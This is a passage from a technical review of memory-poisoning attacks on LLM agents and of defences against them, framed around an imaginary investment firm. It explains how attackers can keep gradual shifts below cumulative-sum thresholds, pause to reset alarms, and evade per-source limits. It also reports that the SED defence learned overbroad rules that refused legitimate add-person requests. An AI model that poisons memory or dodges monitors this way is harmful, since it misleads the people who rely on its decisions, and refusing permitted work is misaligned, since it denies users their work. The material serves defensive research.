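A fixed baseline does not shift with an attacker's changes. The firm could keep a copy of its research log from January and, each week, compare the analyst agent's answers from the current log with its answers from that copy. Under a steady ramp, the gap between them grows by $r$ at every step, and the cumulative sum will eventually detect it.

A fixed baseline causes false alarms whenever real conditions change. Suppose the retailer opens an online shop and its sales really grow. The analyst agent should raise its score, but a comparison with the January baseline will flag this as a deviation. The cumulative sum adds to the problem because it keeps climbing for as long as the difference lasts. After a few such alarms, the staff may start ignoring them or reset the baseline each time. If they reset it without checking the cause, they accept the shift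 as normal, just as a self-updating baseline would.

Using several references helps if they fail in different ways. An agent with an empty log shows what the model would output without stored notes. Both agents receive the same new inputs, as in the Enron test, so a change in the inputs affects both, and a growing difference between them suggests that the memory is the cause. For the same reason, this comparison can't detect a biased feed that both agents read directly. Dongre and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4.1 had the same problem. A frozen copy of the old inputs avoids this problem but brings back the false alarms when the inputs change for good reason.

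Comparing the feed with an independent source can settle some of these cases. If the retailer's published accounts confirm the growth, the firm can move the baseline to the confirmed figure. Moving it to the agents' current figure would be unsafe, because an attacker could use the real change to hide a small false increase. But published accounts may come out only every few months, and there may be no independent source for many of the more subjective judgments in a log, such as whether a new manager is any good.

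A fixed reference also has to come from before the campaign. If the supplier had biased its figures from the first day of the contract, the average would never have shifted, and even a perfect test for change would find nothing. The baseline in the 20-session test by Ahad and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because the false policy was already in the store.

### When the attacker knows the test

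Kloft and Laskov gave their attacker full knowledge, on the principle that a security system should not depend on keeping its workings secret. But their detector monitored web traffic and used a simple distance limit. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested language-model agents, but without an attacker or a sequential test. Neither study shows how well a cumulative sum would work on such agents against an attacker who knows $\mu_0$, $k$ and $h$.

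With a fixed baseline, the attacker's safest course is to keep the average shift below $k$, so that the total keeps falling back towards zero. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 139 readings to detect on average. The attacker can also take breaks, since every perfectly normal reading lowers the total by $k$. With $k = 0.5$, six normal readings cancel a total of 3. A data supplier can easily take a break by sending honest figures for a week. This is harder for someone who has planted notes in a memory store, because those notes still affect the agent whenever a search returns them.

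A fixed baseline therefore limits how large a shift an attacker can sustain for long without much risk of an alarm. Whether this protects the firm depends on how close its decisions are to their thresholds. If the largest shift that could pass unnoticed is worth four points, a company with a score of 50 is fairly safe, but one with a score of 66 is not. The attacker may also not care about an alarm that comes after the purchase, so the detection delay has to be short compared with the time the campaign needs.

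The firm can publish its method but keep its probe questions secret, just as a cipher can be public while its key is not. An attacker who doesn't know which companies the Friday questions cover can't tailor an attack to avoid them. The questions have to stay out of the research log, because the agents, and anyone who has compromised one, could read them there.

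## Tracing a shift to the entries that caused it

After an alarm, the imaginary investment firm knows roughly when its analyst agent began to overrate a company, but not which notes caused the change. Deleting the whole research log would remove years of honest work along with the false notes, so the firm would rather find the notes responsible. The obvious methods for finding them can identify the wrong ones.

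### Why a suspicious entry may not be the cause

*DriftGuard* gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One is harmless, although it has unusual wording, closely matches the request and receives much of the model's attention (the internal weight the model gives each part of its input). Another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the customer's credentials there and reports a successful booking. Only neutralising the routine memory prevents the leak, even though the harmless one stands out more in wording, relevance and attention.

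None of these signals measures what the agent would have done without the entry. They are even less useful against gradual poisoning, because the attacker makes every entry look ordinary.

Reading the record of a run has a similar weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best language-model judges find the faulty step only about 14% of the time on the Who&When benchmark. One difficulty is that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. At the firm, the trading agent's order would look like the fault even if that agent had only followed the analyst agent's score.

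Collecting more records may not help either. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, studied logs that list which memories an agent retrieved and whether it succeeded. If the success rate is a baseline plus the value of each retrieved memory, and every search returns five memories, then a baseline of 0.5 with memories worth 0.02 each predicts a rate of 0.6, and so does a baseline of 0.1 with memories worth 0.1 each. More searches that return five memories cannot show which is right, and Behnam proves the same for any fixed number of results. Varying the number helps. A wider change to retrieval that included this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7% on one set of questions, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

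An investigator may not need these absolute values. In this simple model, the investigator can still use the log to tell that one memory is worse than another, unless searches always return the two together, as could easily happen with several notes about one company.

### Replaying a decision with one entry changed

Counterfactual replay tests an entry directly by running the same task again with that entry removed or neutralised. *DriftGuard* uses it as follows:

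1. The software restores the agent's state just before an action, when the agent has retrieved $K$ memories.
2. A language model rewrites one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction or association, while keeping the useful facts.
3. The agent continues to the end of the task twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. Everything else stays the same, including the random seed.
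4. The software compares the two runs and records which of four events occurred.

The four events are:

- **Action change:** the agent's next action uses a different tool, different inputs or a different order of calls.
- **Attack removal:** the attack succeeds with the original memory but fails with the rewritten one.
- **Violation removal:** the agent breaks a policy only with the original memory.
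- **Task recovery:** the agent completes the user's task only with the rewritten memory.

The researchers repeated each comparison three times and counted an event if it occurred at least twice.

Testing $K$ memories takes $K$ extra replays for every action. With four memories and three repetitions, each action needs 12 altered runs and three unaltered ones, so a task with ten actions would need 150 runs. To avoid these replays in live use, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to predict the four events from what is known before the action. If the highest of the four predicted probabilities for a memory reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites that memory before the agent acts.

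The table compares the trained model with the best general-purpose alternative, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples. The agent under attack ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. MPBench is the benchmark by Dash and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Memories that caused drift | AUROC, DriftGuard | AUROC, Claude Opus 5 | Caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, DriftGuard | Caught at the same rate, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
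| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 55% | 40% |

These results are weaker than they look because harmful memories are rare. Among 1,000 memories from MPBench, about 41 would cause drift. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the model would flag 23 of those and 96 others, so about four in five flags would be false alarms.

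False alarms matter less when the system only rewrites the memories it flags. In live tests on three other benchmarks with three kinds of attack, attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and in 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. The agents also completed more of their real tasks with DriftGuard in every setting. It added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 for the fastest alternative, and direct replay was about 20 times slower. But the thresholds in these tests were between 0.03 and 0.09, so DriftGuard rewrote memories that it rated as probably harmless. At those settings it is a good defence but a poor way to identify which memories caused a shift.

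The live tests covered entries planted to take effect later and openly hostile instructions. One attack put three poisoned memories into each task, but each contained an explicit instruction and could probably have worked alone. *DriftGuard* lists interactions among memories as a limitation and cites MemCollusion, an attack that combines harmless-looking fragments, but does not test the defence against it. The training method could also exclude the entries a gradual attacker would use, because the researchers discarded any comparison in which the rewriting did not remove the suspected cause, and a mildly flattering news item has no harmful instruction to remove.

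### Does the replay match the original run?

A replay is informative only if the agent would have repeated its original behaviour with nothing changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, using a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. Replays from exact copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. They diverged because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored it, every replay matched.

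The faulty copies all agreed, so comparing two replays would not have revealed the problem. An investigator should instead compare an unaltered replay with the original run. How much the fault matters in practice is less clear, because the task's outcome was the same in every case.

Shah notes that language models hosted by a provider can give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Investigators therefore have to compare how often an outcome occurs over many replays. Three replays may be too few, because if the action differed by chance in 20% of comparisons, a two-out-of-three vote would record an action change for about 10% of harmless entries. Shared random seeds should lower this rate where the model supports them.

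Replay can also test a step in the agent's work instead of a memory. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the rest and counts that step as a cause if the outcome changes. Shah points out that redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. He therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. At the firm, this rule might identify the analyst agent's last revision of the score, but it would not identify the notes behind that revision.

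### An audit after the harm

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from harm that someone has already observed. For each harmful event, it removes one retrieved memory at a time, replays the event and measures how much the harm falls. It also compares memories with similar meanings and gives a higher score to those that contradict their neighbours. It combines the two scores, with 60% of the weight on replay, and deletes the highest-ranked memories only after examining every event.

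The researchers tested the audit on MINJA, an attack that plants records in memory to take effect later, using three older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a version of DeepSeek). On question answering, with 20% of the memory poisoned, the audit cut the attack success rate on the two GPT models from 50–70% to zero. DeepSeek's rate after the audit is 10% in one table and zero in another. On a simulated shopping site, with 15% of the memory poisoned, the rate fell from at least 80% to zero on all three models.

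The audit stopped working when poisoned records made up about a quarter of the memory. The attack then succeeded in 40% to 70% of the question-answering cases and 80% to 87% of the shopping cases. Tan and colleagues explain that removing one poisoned record leaves others to support the same harm. The poisoned records also agree with one another, so they no longer stand out as contradictions.

The results also depend heavily on the 60% weight. On question answering with GPT-4o, the attack success rate after the audit was zero with a weight of 60%, but 34% with a weight of 40% and 29% with a weight of 80%. Such a narrow optimum suggests that the 60% weight may work less well on a new memory than it did in these tests.

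### Ten entries and no culprit

Replaying a decision with one entry removed at a time can miss every false entry when a campaign has more of them than it needs, as with the twelve flattering items in the earlier example. Removing entries in larger groups can expose such a campaign. Suppose an agent buys a share when its inclination to buy reaches 0.8, and the only influences on that decision are ten false entries that each add 0.1.

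| Entries removed | Remaining total | Does the agent buy? | Groups of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 45 |
| 3 | 0.7 | No | 120 |

A replay that checks only whether the purchase happens therefore won't identify any single entry or pair as the cause. Removing any three entries stops the purchase, so that result doesn't single out the first three tested.

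The outcome also depends on how much the attacker overshoots. With only eight false entries, the total would be exactly 0.8, so removing any one would stop the purchase. Under one-at-a-time replay, each of the eight would then count as fully responsible.

The problem arises partly because buying is a yes-or-no outcome. If the firm can measure the total instead of only the decision, it will see the total fall from 1.0 to 0.9 when it removes one entry, and it can detect every false entry this way. In practice, this takes many replays. If an entry adds two points on the analyst agent's 100-point scale and the score varies between replays with a standard deviation of 8, the firm would need about 128 replays with the entry and 128 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

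Testing larger groups of entries works on the purchase itself, but the number of groups grows quickly. If the ten false entries are mixed with 90 neutral ones, there are 161,700 groups of three, and only 120 of them stop the purchase.

The firm can cut this number by choosing groups for a reason. If the log records who wrote each note, the firm can remove everything from a particular supplier and check in one comparison whether the agent still buys. The firm can also use the copies of its log that it saved every Friday. If the inclination to buy rose steadily over a year, testing the middle copy first and halving the range each time would take about six tests to find the week the agent began to buy. But the eighth false entry arrived that week, so the campaign would have started earlier.

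### Dividing the blame

Shapley values divide responsibility for an outcome among everything that contributed to it. If the ten false entries are added to an empty log in random order, the agent starts to buy when the eighth entry arrives, so that entry receives all the blame for that ordering. Each entry is equally likely to come eighth, so on average each receives a tenth of the blame.

Formally, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the agent buys when it sees only the group of entries $S$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ entries, the share of entry $i$ is:

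$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$

The sum runs over every group $S$ that does not contain $i$. In the example, adding $i$ changes the decision only when $S$ has seven entries. There are 36 such groups, each with a weight of 1/360, so the sum is 0.1. A neutral entry never changes the decision, so its sum is 0.

An exact calculation has to test every possible group of entries, which means 1,024 groups for ten entries and more than a million for 20, before any repetition to allow for the model's randomness. Researchers therefore sample random orderings of the entries, a method that *TracLLM* (2025) describes for tracing a model's output to passages in a long text. Sampling can still require many replays. Under a bound in *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), estimating the shares of 100 entries to within 0.05 with 95% confidence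 takes at most about 6,600 orderings, each of which needs up to 100 replays. More efficient methods exist, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses one whose computation grows roughly in proportion to $n \log n$.

### Have any of these tools faced entries that act only together?

The closest work is by Yang, Sun and colleagues, who added factual errors to the memories of an assistant running on Kimi K2.6, in 745 cases drawn from long conversations. In 285 cases, they planted two errors, either of which could cause a wrong answer alone. In 85 others, the two errors caused a wrong answer only in combination. Their method, MeClear, estimates Shapley values from 16 random orderings, hides the memories with the most harmful values and checks whether the answer improves.

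When either error alone was enough to cause the wrong answer, one-at-a-time removal found 12.3% of these errors and restored the right answer in 6.3% of cases, compared with 83.2% and 68.4% for MeClear. This matches the paper's proof that when several entries can each cause the same harm alone, removing them one at a time assigns no blame to any of them, while Shapley values divide the blame equally. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that duplicate each other's work.

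For errors that acted only together, MeClear restored the right answer in 91.8% of cases. Judging by the study's overall totals, removing entries one at a time worked about as well, at roughly nine in ten. This is unsurprising, because removing either member of a pair that needs both is enough to stop it. The same is true of the eight entries that only just reach 0.8. The study did not include the harder case, in which a campaign has more entries than it needs but no single entry is enough alone.

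The Shapley method, MeClear, also had little advantage over ContextCite, which takes less computation and fits a simple statistical model to the results of 32 random removals. MeClear restored the right answer in 82.3% of all cases and ContextCite in 81.5%. Both methods also hid some harmless memories.

Shah tested Shapley values on an artificial model in which a failure needed two bad steps. The method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing, so the sum was close to the correct total of 0.91. This confirms the calculation, but the test used steps instead of memories and did not involve a real agent. None of these studies tested a slow campaign or a large set of records built to work in combination, such as those in *MemIncept*.

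A slow campaign would take more work to trace than in these tests, where all the memories are in front of the agent at one decision. If the analyst agent keeps a running view of a company, its latest decision may depend on that view and on none of the original notes. To test a note from January, the firm would have to remove it and rerun every later task it could have influenced. With ten such tasks for each note, testing 100 notes one at a time would take 1,000 reruns.

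Even a perfect attribution would not show whether an influential note was false, because an accurate report of a new contract could push the agent towards buying as strongly as an invented one. After finding the influential notes, the firm would still have to check them against company filings or another independent source. Removing all of one supplier's notes is still the starting point that takes the least work, but an attacker who wrote under several names could make sure that removing the notes under any one name did not change the decision.

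## Limiting how far shared context can be moved

Tracing a shift takes many replays and can start only after the agents have acted, so a firm would do better to limit the shift in advance. Most published defences reject entries that look suspicious, which stops conspicuous attacks but doesn't limit the combined effect of the remaining entries. Other defences limit the combined effect of all entries from one source or one period, however ordinary each entry looks. This sets a bound on how far an attacker can shift the context, however patient they are.

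### Screening new entries

MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, shows that an attack's success depends heavily on how readily an agent saves information. Each of its 3,240 test cases contains one hostile payload, so the benchmark tests attacks that are planted once and take effect later. The researchers ran two agent systems on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked whether the agent saved the payload's meaning and whether a saved entry then affected a related task in a later session.

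| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: effective, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: effective, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instruction to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction that waits for a likely reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| One claim repeated across the inputs | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
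| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Of these, the repeated claim most resembles gradual poisoning, because the agent's summariser treats repetition as a sign of importance. But one saved entry is enough to produce the effect.

A plausible false fact passed both stages in about 0.5% of cases on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and loads its saved memory into every session. Saving and retrieving less is therefore a defence in itself, though Dash and colleagues did not measure how much useful information OpenClaw failed to save.

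They also tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the payloads and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4% of payloads with a recognisable pattern, such as an instruction, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary content. DataFilter caught 23% of all payloads and flagged more than half of the harmless inputs. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for ordinary-looking payloads from 18.3% to 46.7%, and its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. The payloads were not tailored to any of the detectors.

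If a filter catches 42.5% of a news supplier's slanted notes, the supplier would have to send about 17 to get ten into the imaginary investment firm's research log. The filter slows the campaign but doesn't limit how many notes eventually get in. Suspending any supplier after one flag would help more, because ten slanted notes would have only a 0.4% chance of all passing if the filter judges each independently. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, an honest supplier that sends 100 notes would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Notes in the same style will also probably pass or fail together, so a supplier that finds a style that passes could keep using it.

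Instructions that tell an assistant to resist false memories have a similar weakness. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a system prompt with such instructions on Kimi K2.6. One version of their attack planted a false memory in 6.2% of attempts, but a stronger version succeeded in 64.6%. The prompt interfered little with normal use, since the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to save.

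*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents AM-Sentry, a defence that combines a saving policy with three levels of strictness and an optional screen that removes suspicious memories after a search. It was designed against GhostWriter, an attack that plants memories through emails and other messages. Without the defence, GhostWriter planted its payload about 98% of the time and had an average activation rate of about 60% across five agent designs. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces these rates with little loss of usefulness. However, its retrieval screen looks for vulnerabilities and hidden directives, and a mildly flattering report about a company contains neither.

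A trust score can reject harmless entries or accept poisoned ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested one on an agent that answers questions about health records. The score combined checks of the agent's code and its answer's relevance with a check for known attack phrases. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no long-term memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

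The system also lowered an entry's score as it aged, but in a simulation this removed none of the 82. The researchers had designed the attacks to ask for meaningful clinical calculations so that they would pass the defence's checks. But the defence could compare the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a live system would not have.

### Retrieving fewer entries

Legitimate entries already in memory protected the health-record agent better than the trust score did. Sunil and colleagues used MINJA, which plants records through ordinary queries, to make the agent confuse one patient with another. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%.

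The agent retrieved three entries per question in these tests. When the researchers doubled the number of attack queries from two to four, the success rate hardly changed, because the search still ranked honest entries about the patient higher. Retrieving more entries let the poisoned ones in:

| Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

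A limit on retrieval caps how many poisoned entries can directly affect one decision, but not their share of the entries retrieved, because an attacker whose entries outrank the honest ones could fill all three places. The limit also leaves out honest entries that might have corrected the false ones. The evidence is narrow because the study used one pair of patients, one question and older models.

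### Undoing changes to stored state

StateGuard, the defence by Xu and colleagues, works after an agent finishes a conversation. Other models audit each change the agent made to the stored state, and the software undoes the changes they consider risky. Without a defence, the average harm score on the researchers' benchmark, ULSPB, ranged from 4.35 to 6.42 across four models. With three auditors voting, it fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, at a cost of less than half a US cent per conversation.

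These auditors looked for the same three problems that the score measures, which could make the defence look better than it is. But auditors given only a general question about future harm did almost as well, with scores of 0.02 to 0.47.

The larger drawback is lost memory, because the version with three specialised auditors also undid 49% to 61% of harmless changes. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of rejecting them, but at these rates users would face many requests and might start approving them without reading them.

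The benchmark did not test attackers who knew about the audit. Such an attacker could keep the changes in each conversation small enough to pass, because StateGuard compares the stored state only with what it was before that conversation. An audit that also compared the stored state with a copy from several months earlier would measure the accumulated change.

Restoring that older copy would remove everything added since it was made, both the attacker's additions and all the honest work. Only the shift already in the copy would remain.

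### Limiting what an entry may authorise

Provenance can help by showing who wrote an entry and by restricting what the entry can make an agent do. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) takes the first approach. The server adds a cryptographic signature to every entry that arrives through the normal route, and searches ignore entries without a valid one. Against an attacker who wrote directly to the database, this cut the attack success rate from 93–100% to zero, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The result also held for entries worded to evade content filters. But signatures do not stop a legitimate user from adding false entries. At the imaginary firm, the data agent's note on a biased sales figure would carry a valid signature.

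Sharma argues that signatures or something similar are necessary because no filter that judges content alone can guarantee safety. The proof constructs a fluent false statement that is relevant enough to pass. The theorem is too broad as stated, since a filter that rejects everything is safe, but the argument fits the results on MPBench. A filter cannot tell a false policy from a real one if they differ only in whether they are true.

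A signature records who wrote an entry, but the entry may still trigger actions that its writer had no right to order. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system that ties an entry's authority to its original source, so a summary of an outside document has no more authority than the document itself. Across eight models, no attack on the system succeeded, and it allowed all the legitimate actions in the test.

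The test included attackers who tried to hide an entry's origin through summaries, repetition or apparent corroboration. These attempts succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored content. Summaries and repetition succeeded 47% of the time against a defence that tracked which earlier entries each entry came from.

Giving outside notes low authority limits what an outsider can authorise, but the notes can still influence what an agent believes. A supplier's note could never approve a payment or raise a trading limit, however many agents restated it. But the trading agent already has permission to buy shares within its limits, so the supplier only has to make a purchase look sensible. Low authority would therefore not stop a slow campaign to raise a company's score, though requiring stronger evidence before large orders would reduce the damage.

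### Voting over random samples

Sharma's second defence gives a numerical bound against attackers who can sign their entries. The system retrieves 20 entries, draws five at random and answers the question from those. It does this five times and returns the majority answer. If $t$ of the 20 entries are poisoned, the chance $p$ that a sample contains none of them is:

$p = \binom{20 - t}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5}$

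In the worst case, one poisoned entry is enough to corrupt an answer. The attack then succeeds when at least three of the five samples contain one, so its success rate is at most:

$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (1 - p)^i \, p^{5 - i}$

| Poisoned entries among the 20 | Chance that a sample contains at least one | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% |
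| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 94.7% |

This bound does little against a campaign because it covers a fixed number of poisoned entries and weakens quickly as that number grows. In tests, attacks using one poisoned entry succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. In a smaller memory with ten honest entries, attacks using three poisoned entries succeeded in 92.7% of trials.

The defence may work better when several poisoned entries must act together. If an agent changes its answer only after reading three particular entries, a sample contains all three less than 1% of the time, so a corrupted majority is very unlikely. The attacker can respond by adding more poisoned entries. If half of the 20 entries are poisoned and any three are enough to change the answer, each sample has an even chance of containing at least three, and the majority vote has an even chance of being corrupted.

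Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, and each question needed five answers instead of one. The software also has to count votes by meaning rather than wording. In one run, the attacker won 93% of the votes when the software looked for identical text, because the false answers used similar words and the honest ones varied. The attacker won 13% when a model judged what each answer meant. But the test specified the true and false answers in advance, and a live system would have to group answers by meaning without that information.

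Sharma compared this with a simpler check based on another defence, A-MemGuard. The check answers each question with and without memory, and uses the answer without memory if the two differ. It held the attack to 3.8%, compared with 8.0% for voting, but without a guarantee. However, legitimate memories also change answers. A model can only know an invented company's expense limit from memory, so a strict version of this check would discard the memory when the agent needed it.

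### Expiry, and how a summary defeats it

Expiry can limit a campaign however long it lasts. Suppose that each poisoned entry shifts an agent's behaviour by at most $e$, the attacker adds one a day, and every entry expires after $W$ days. At most $W$ poisoned entries are then active at once, so:

$\text{total shift} \leq eW$

In the earlier example, each flattering item added two points to a company's score of 50, and the trading agent bought at 70. If items expire after seven days, a supplier that publishes one a day can add at most 14 points, which raises the score to 64. With a ten-day limit, the score could reach 70. A supplier that published three items a day could add 42 points within the seven-day limit, so the firm also needs to cap how many items from one source count each day. If each item adds $e$ points and expires after $W$ days, a cap of $c$ items a day limits the source to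 adding $ecW$ points.

The firm also has to enforce $e$. A language model has no built-in limit on how far one entry can move it, and many planted entries that take effect later succeed on their own. The firm could have the analyst agent score each note separately and have software cut any contribution above two points. Expiry would still remove accurate notes along with false ones. A seven-day limit might suit news, but it would erase most of what the firm knows about a company's history.

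A summary can break the bound by preserving the effect of expired items. Suppose the analyst agent summarizes the first week's items in a view dated day 8. By day 14, the original items have expired, but the view still carries their 14 points and seven new items add another 14, bringing the score to 78. If each week's view restates the last, the shift can keep growing by 14 points a week.

Keeping lineage restores the bound if the software deletes or rebuilds a view as soon as any of its sources expires, and if the agent does not count a note twice, once directly and once through the view. Deleting views this way can erase a large share of the memory when a view draws on many notes, as the test of LinEra showed.

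In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) show the same failure in real memory systems, without an attacker. They gave five systems an old policy and the stricter policy that replaced it. In two configurations, Graphiti with its normal settings and Mem0 with its usual filter switched off, searches returned the old policy even though the system had marked it as revoked, and always ranked it above the new one. The agents saw the text of both policies but not the mark, and chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

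Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, while excluding revoked records from the search lowered it to zero. But the filter failed once an agent had acted on the old policy and saved its decision, because the decision was a new record that wasn't marked as revoked. When the researchers saved such decisions directly, the next agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of cases, and an agent two steps later did so in 83.1%, despite the filter. When Graphiti's own process saved the decisions, it kept an active record in only 22 of 358 cases, so the unsafe rate with the filter was much lower, at 7.5% to 12.8%.

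Shen and colleagues also built a guard that withholds marked records and the older of two conflicting facts. When the memory systems had to infer from the text which policy was out of date, the guard wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current facts. The guard also favours whoever writes last, because it prefers newer facts.

### Combining several sources

If a decision depends on numbers from several sources, the way the firm combines them can limit how far a corrupted minority can move the result. Suppose 11 sources estimate a retailer's sales growth and an attacker controls three. The eight honest estimates, in percent, are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their mean is zero. If each corrupted source reports 110%, the mean of all 11 is 30%. The attacker can raise the mean without limit by reporting higher figures.

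The median is the sixth of the 11 estimates in order. With the three false figures at the top, it is the sixth-lowest honest estimate, 1%, and the attacker cannot push it any higher. With three corrupted sources out of 11, the median always lies between the third-lowest and third-highest honest estimates. The guarantee fails once the attacker controls six sources.

An attacker can still bias the median within that range, and doesn't need extreme figures to do it. Three estimates of 1.5% would also have moved the median from 0% to 1%. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, the third-highest of eight estimates is on average about 0.47 standard deviations above the true value. An attacker could cause a bias of that size every day. It is more than twice the bias that led to a purchase in the earlier sales feed example. A cumulative sum alarm could catch a change of this size, but only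 if the attack began after the firm had set its baseline.

A median also discards good information. If one supplier is the first to learn of a real rise in sales, its figure has little effect until most of the others report the rise. The bound fails if six of the 11 sources resell the same corrupted survey.

The firm could ask the analyst agent for a separate score based on each source's notes and take the median of those scores, since text itself has no median. It could also require that a purchase still make sense after software removes any one supplier's notes and everything derived from them. This rule would stop any single supplier from causing a purchase, whatever it wrote and however long it waited. However, the firm would miss opportunities that only one supplier had found, and a supplier that wrote under two names could evade the rule.

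### Separate stores

Separate memory stores limit how many agents one entry can reach. They matter most for agents that check one another's work, because a second opinion drawn from the same store is not independent. In another test by Shen and colleagues, three agents shared a store, and one of them reviewed the policy that governed another's decision. The reviewer received its own question and did not see the first agent's proposal. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer did too in 96.3% of cases. The rate was still 81.7% when the first agent saved nothing to the store, because both agents had found the same revoked policy.

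The firm could give a reviewing agent its own store, built only from company filings, and let the trading agent act only when both agents agree. An attacker would then have to shift both stores to cause a purchase. The agents would duplicate some work, and the reviewer would lose access to what the others had learned. Separation does not limit how far each store can be shifted, and it does not help if both agents read the same biased feed.

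### A defence that learns to refuse

Some defences learn from attacks, which lets attackers influence the defence. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) examines an agent's completed runs and writes a security rule whenever it finds a harmful run. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* describes an attack that uses this process to cause refusals. A hidden instruction made the agent add an outsider to a private chat channel. SED recognised the harm, but often wrote a rule against adding people in general.

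In ten repetitions with an agent running on Nemotron, the success rate of legitimate requests to add or invite people fell from 100% to 36%. In a second batch of runs, it was 52%. Unrelated tasks still succeeded and the defence still blocked the original attack, so measuring only attack success would not have revealed the drop.

One harmful run was enough to plant the rule in memory, and repeating the attack did not make the rule broader. The attack is therefore a single plant with a delayed effect rather than gradual poisoning. The success rate recovered to about 60–65% during later harmless use, but the rule remained. The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction, and three of the five models tested did not.

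Two changes to SED recovered some of the lost work. The first showed the system a similar but legitimate request before it wrote a rule. The second tested each new rule on eight made-up legitimate requests and narrowed the rule if it was too broad. In the second batch of Nemotron runs, the first change raised the success rate from 52% to 82%, and the second raised it to 88%. On GPT-OSS-120B, the rate rose from 44% to 72% with the first change and to 60% with the second. The agent still refused some requests that the rule correctly allowed, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

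SED resisted several attempts to corrupt it directly. The researchers flooded its memory to bury a useful rule, but searches still found the rule because they ranked by relevance. They also split a harmful action into steps that looked harmless, and SED recognised the combined harm in all three cases. This result is small but encouraging for defences against gradual attacks. However, SED had the whole sequence in one record, and a slow campaign would spread its steps over many.

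SED can also poison itself without an attacker. It sometimes classified legitimate but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and these mistakes can produce the same kind of restrictive rule.
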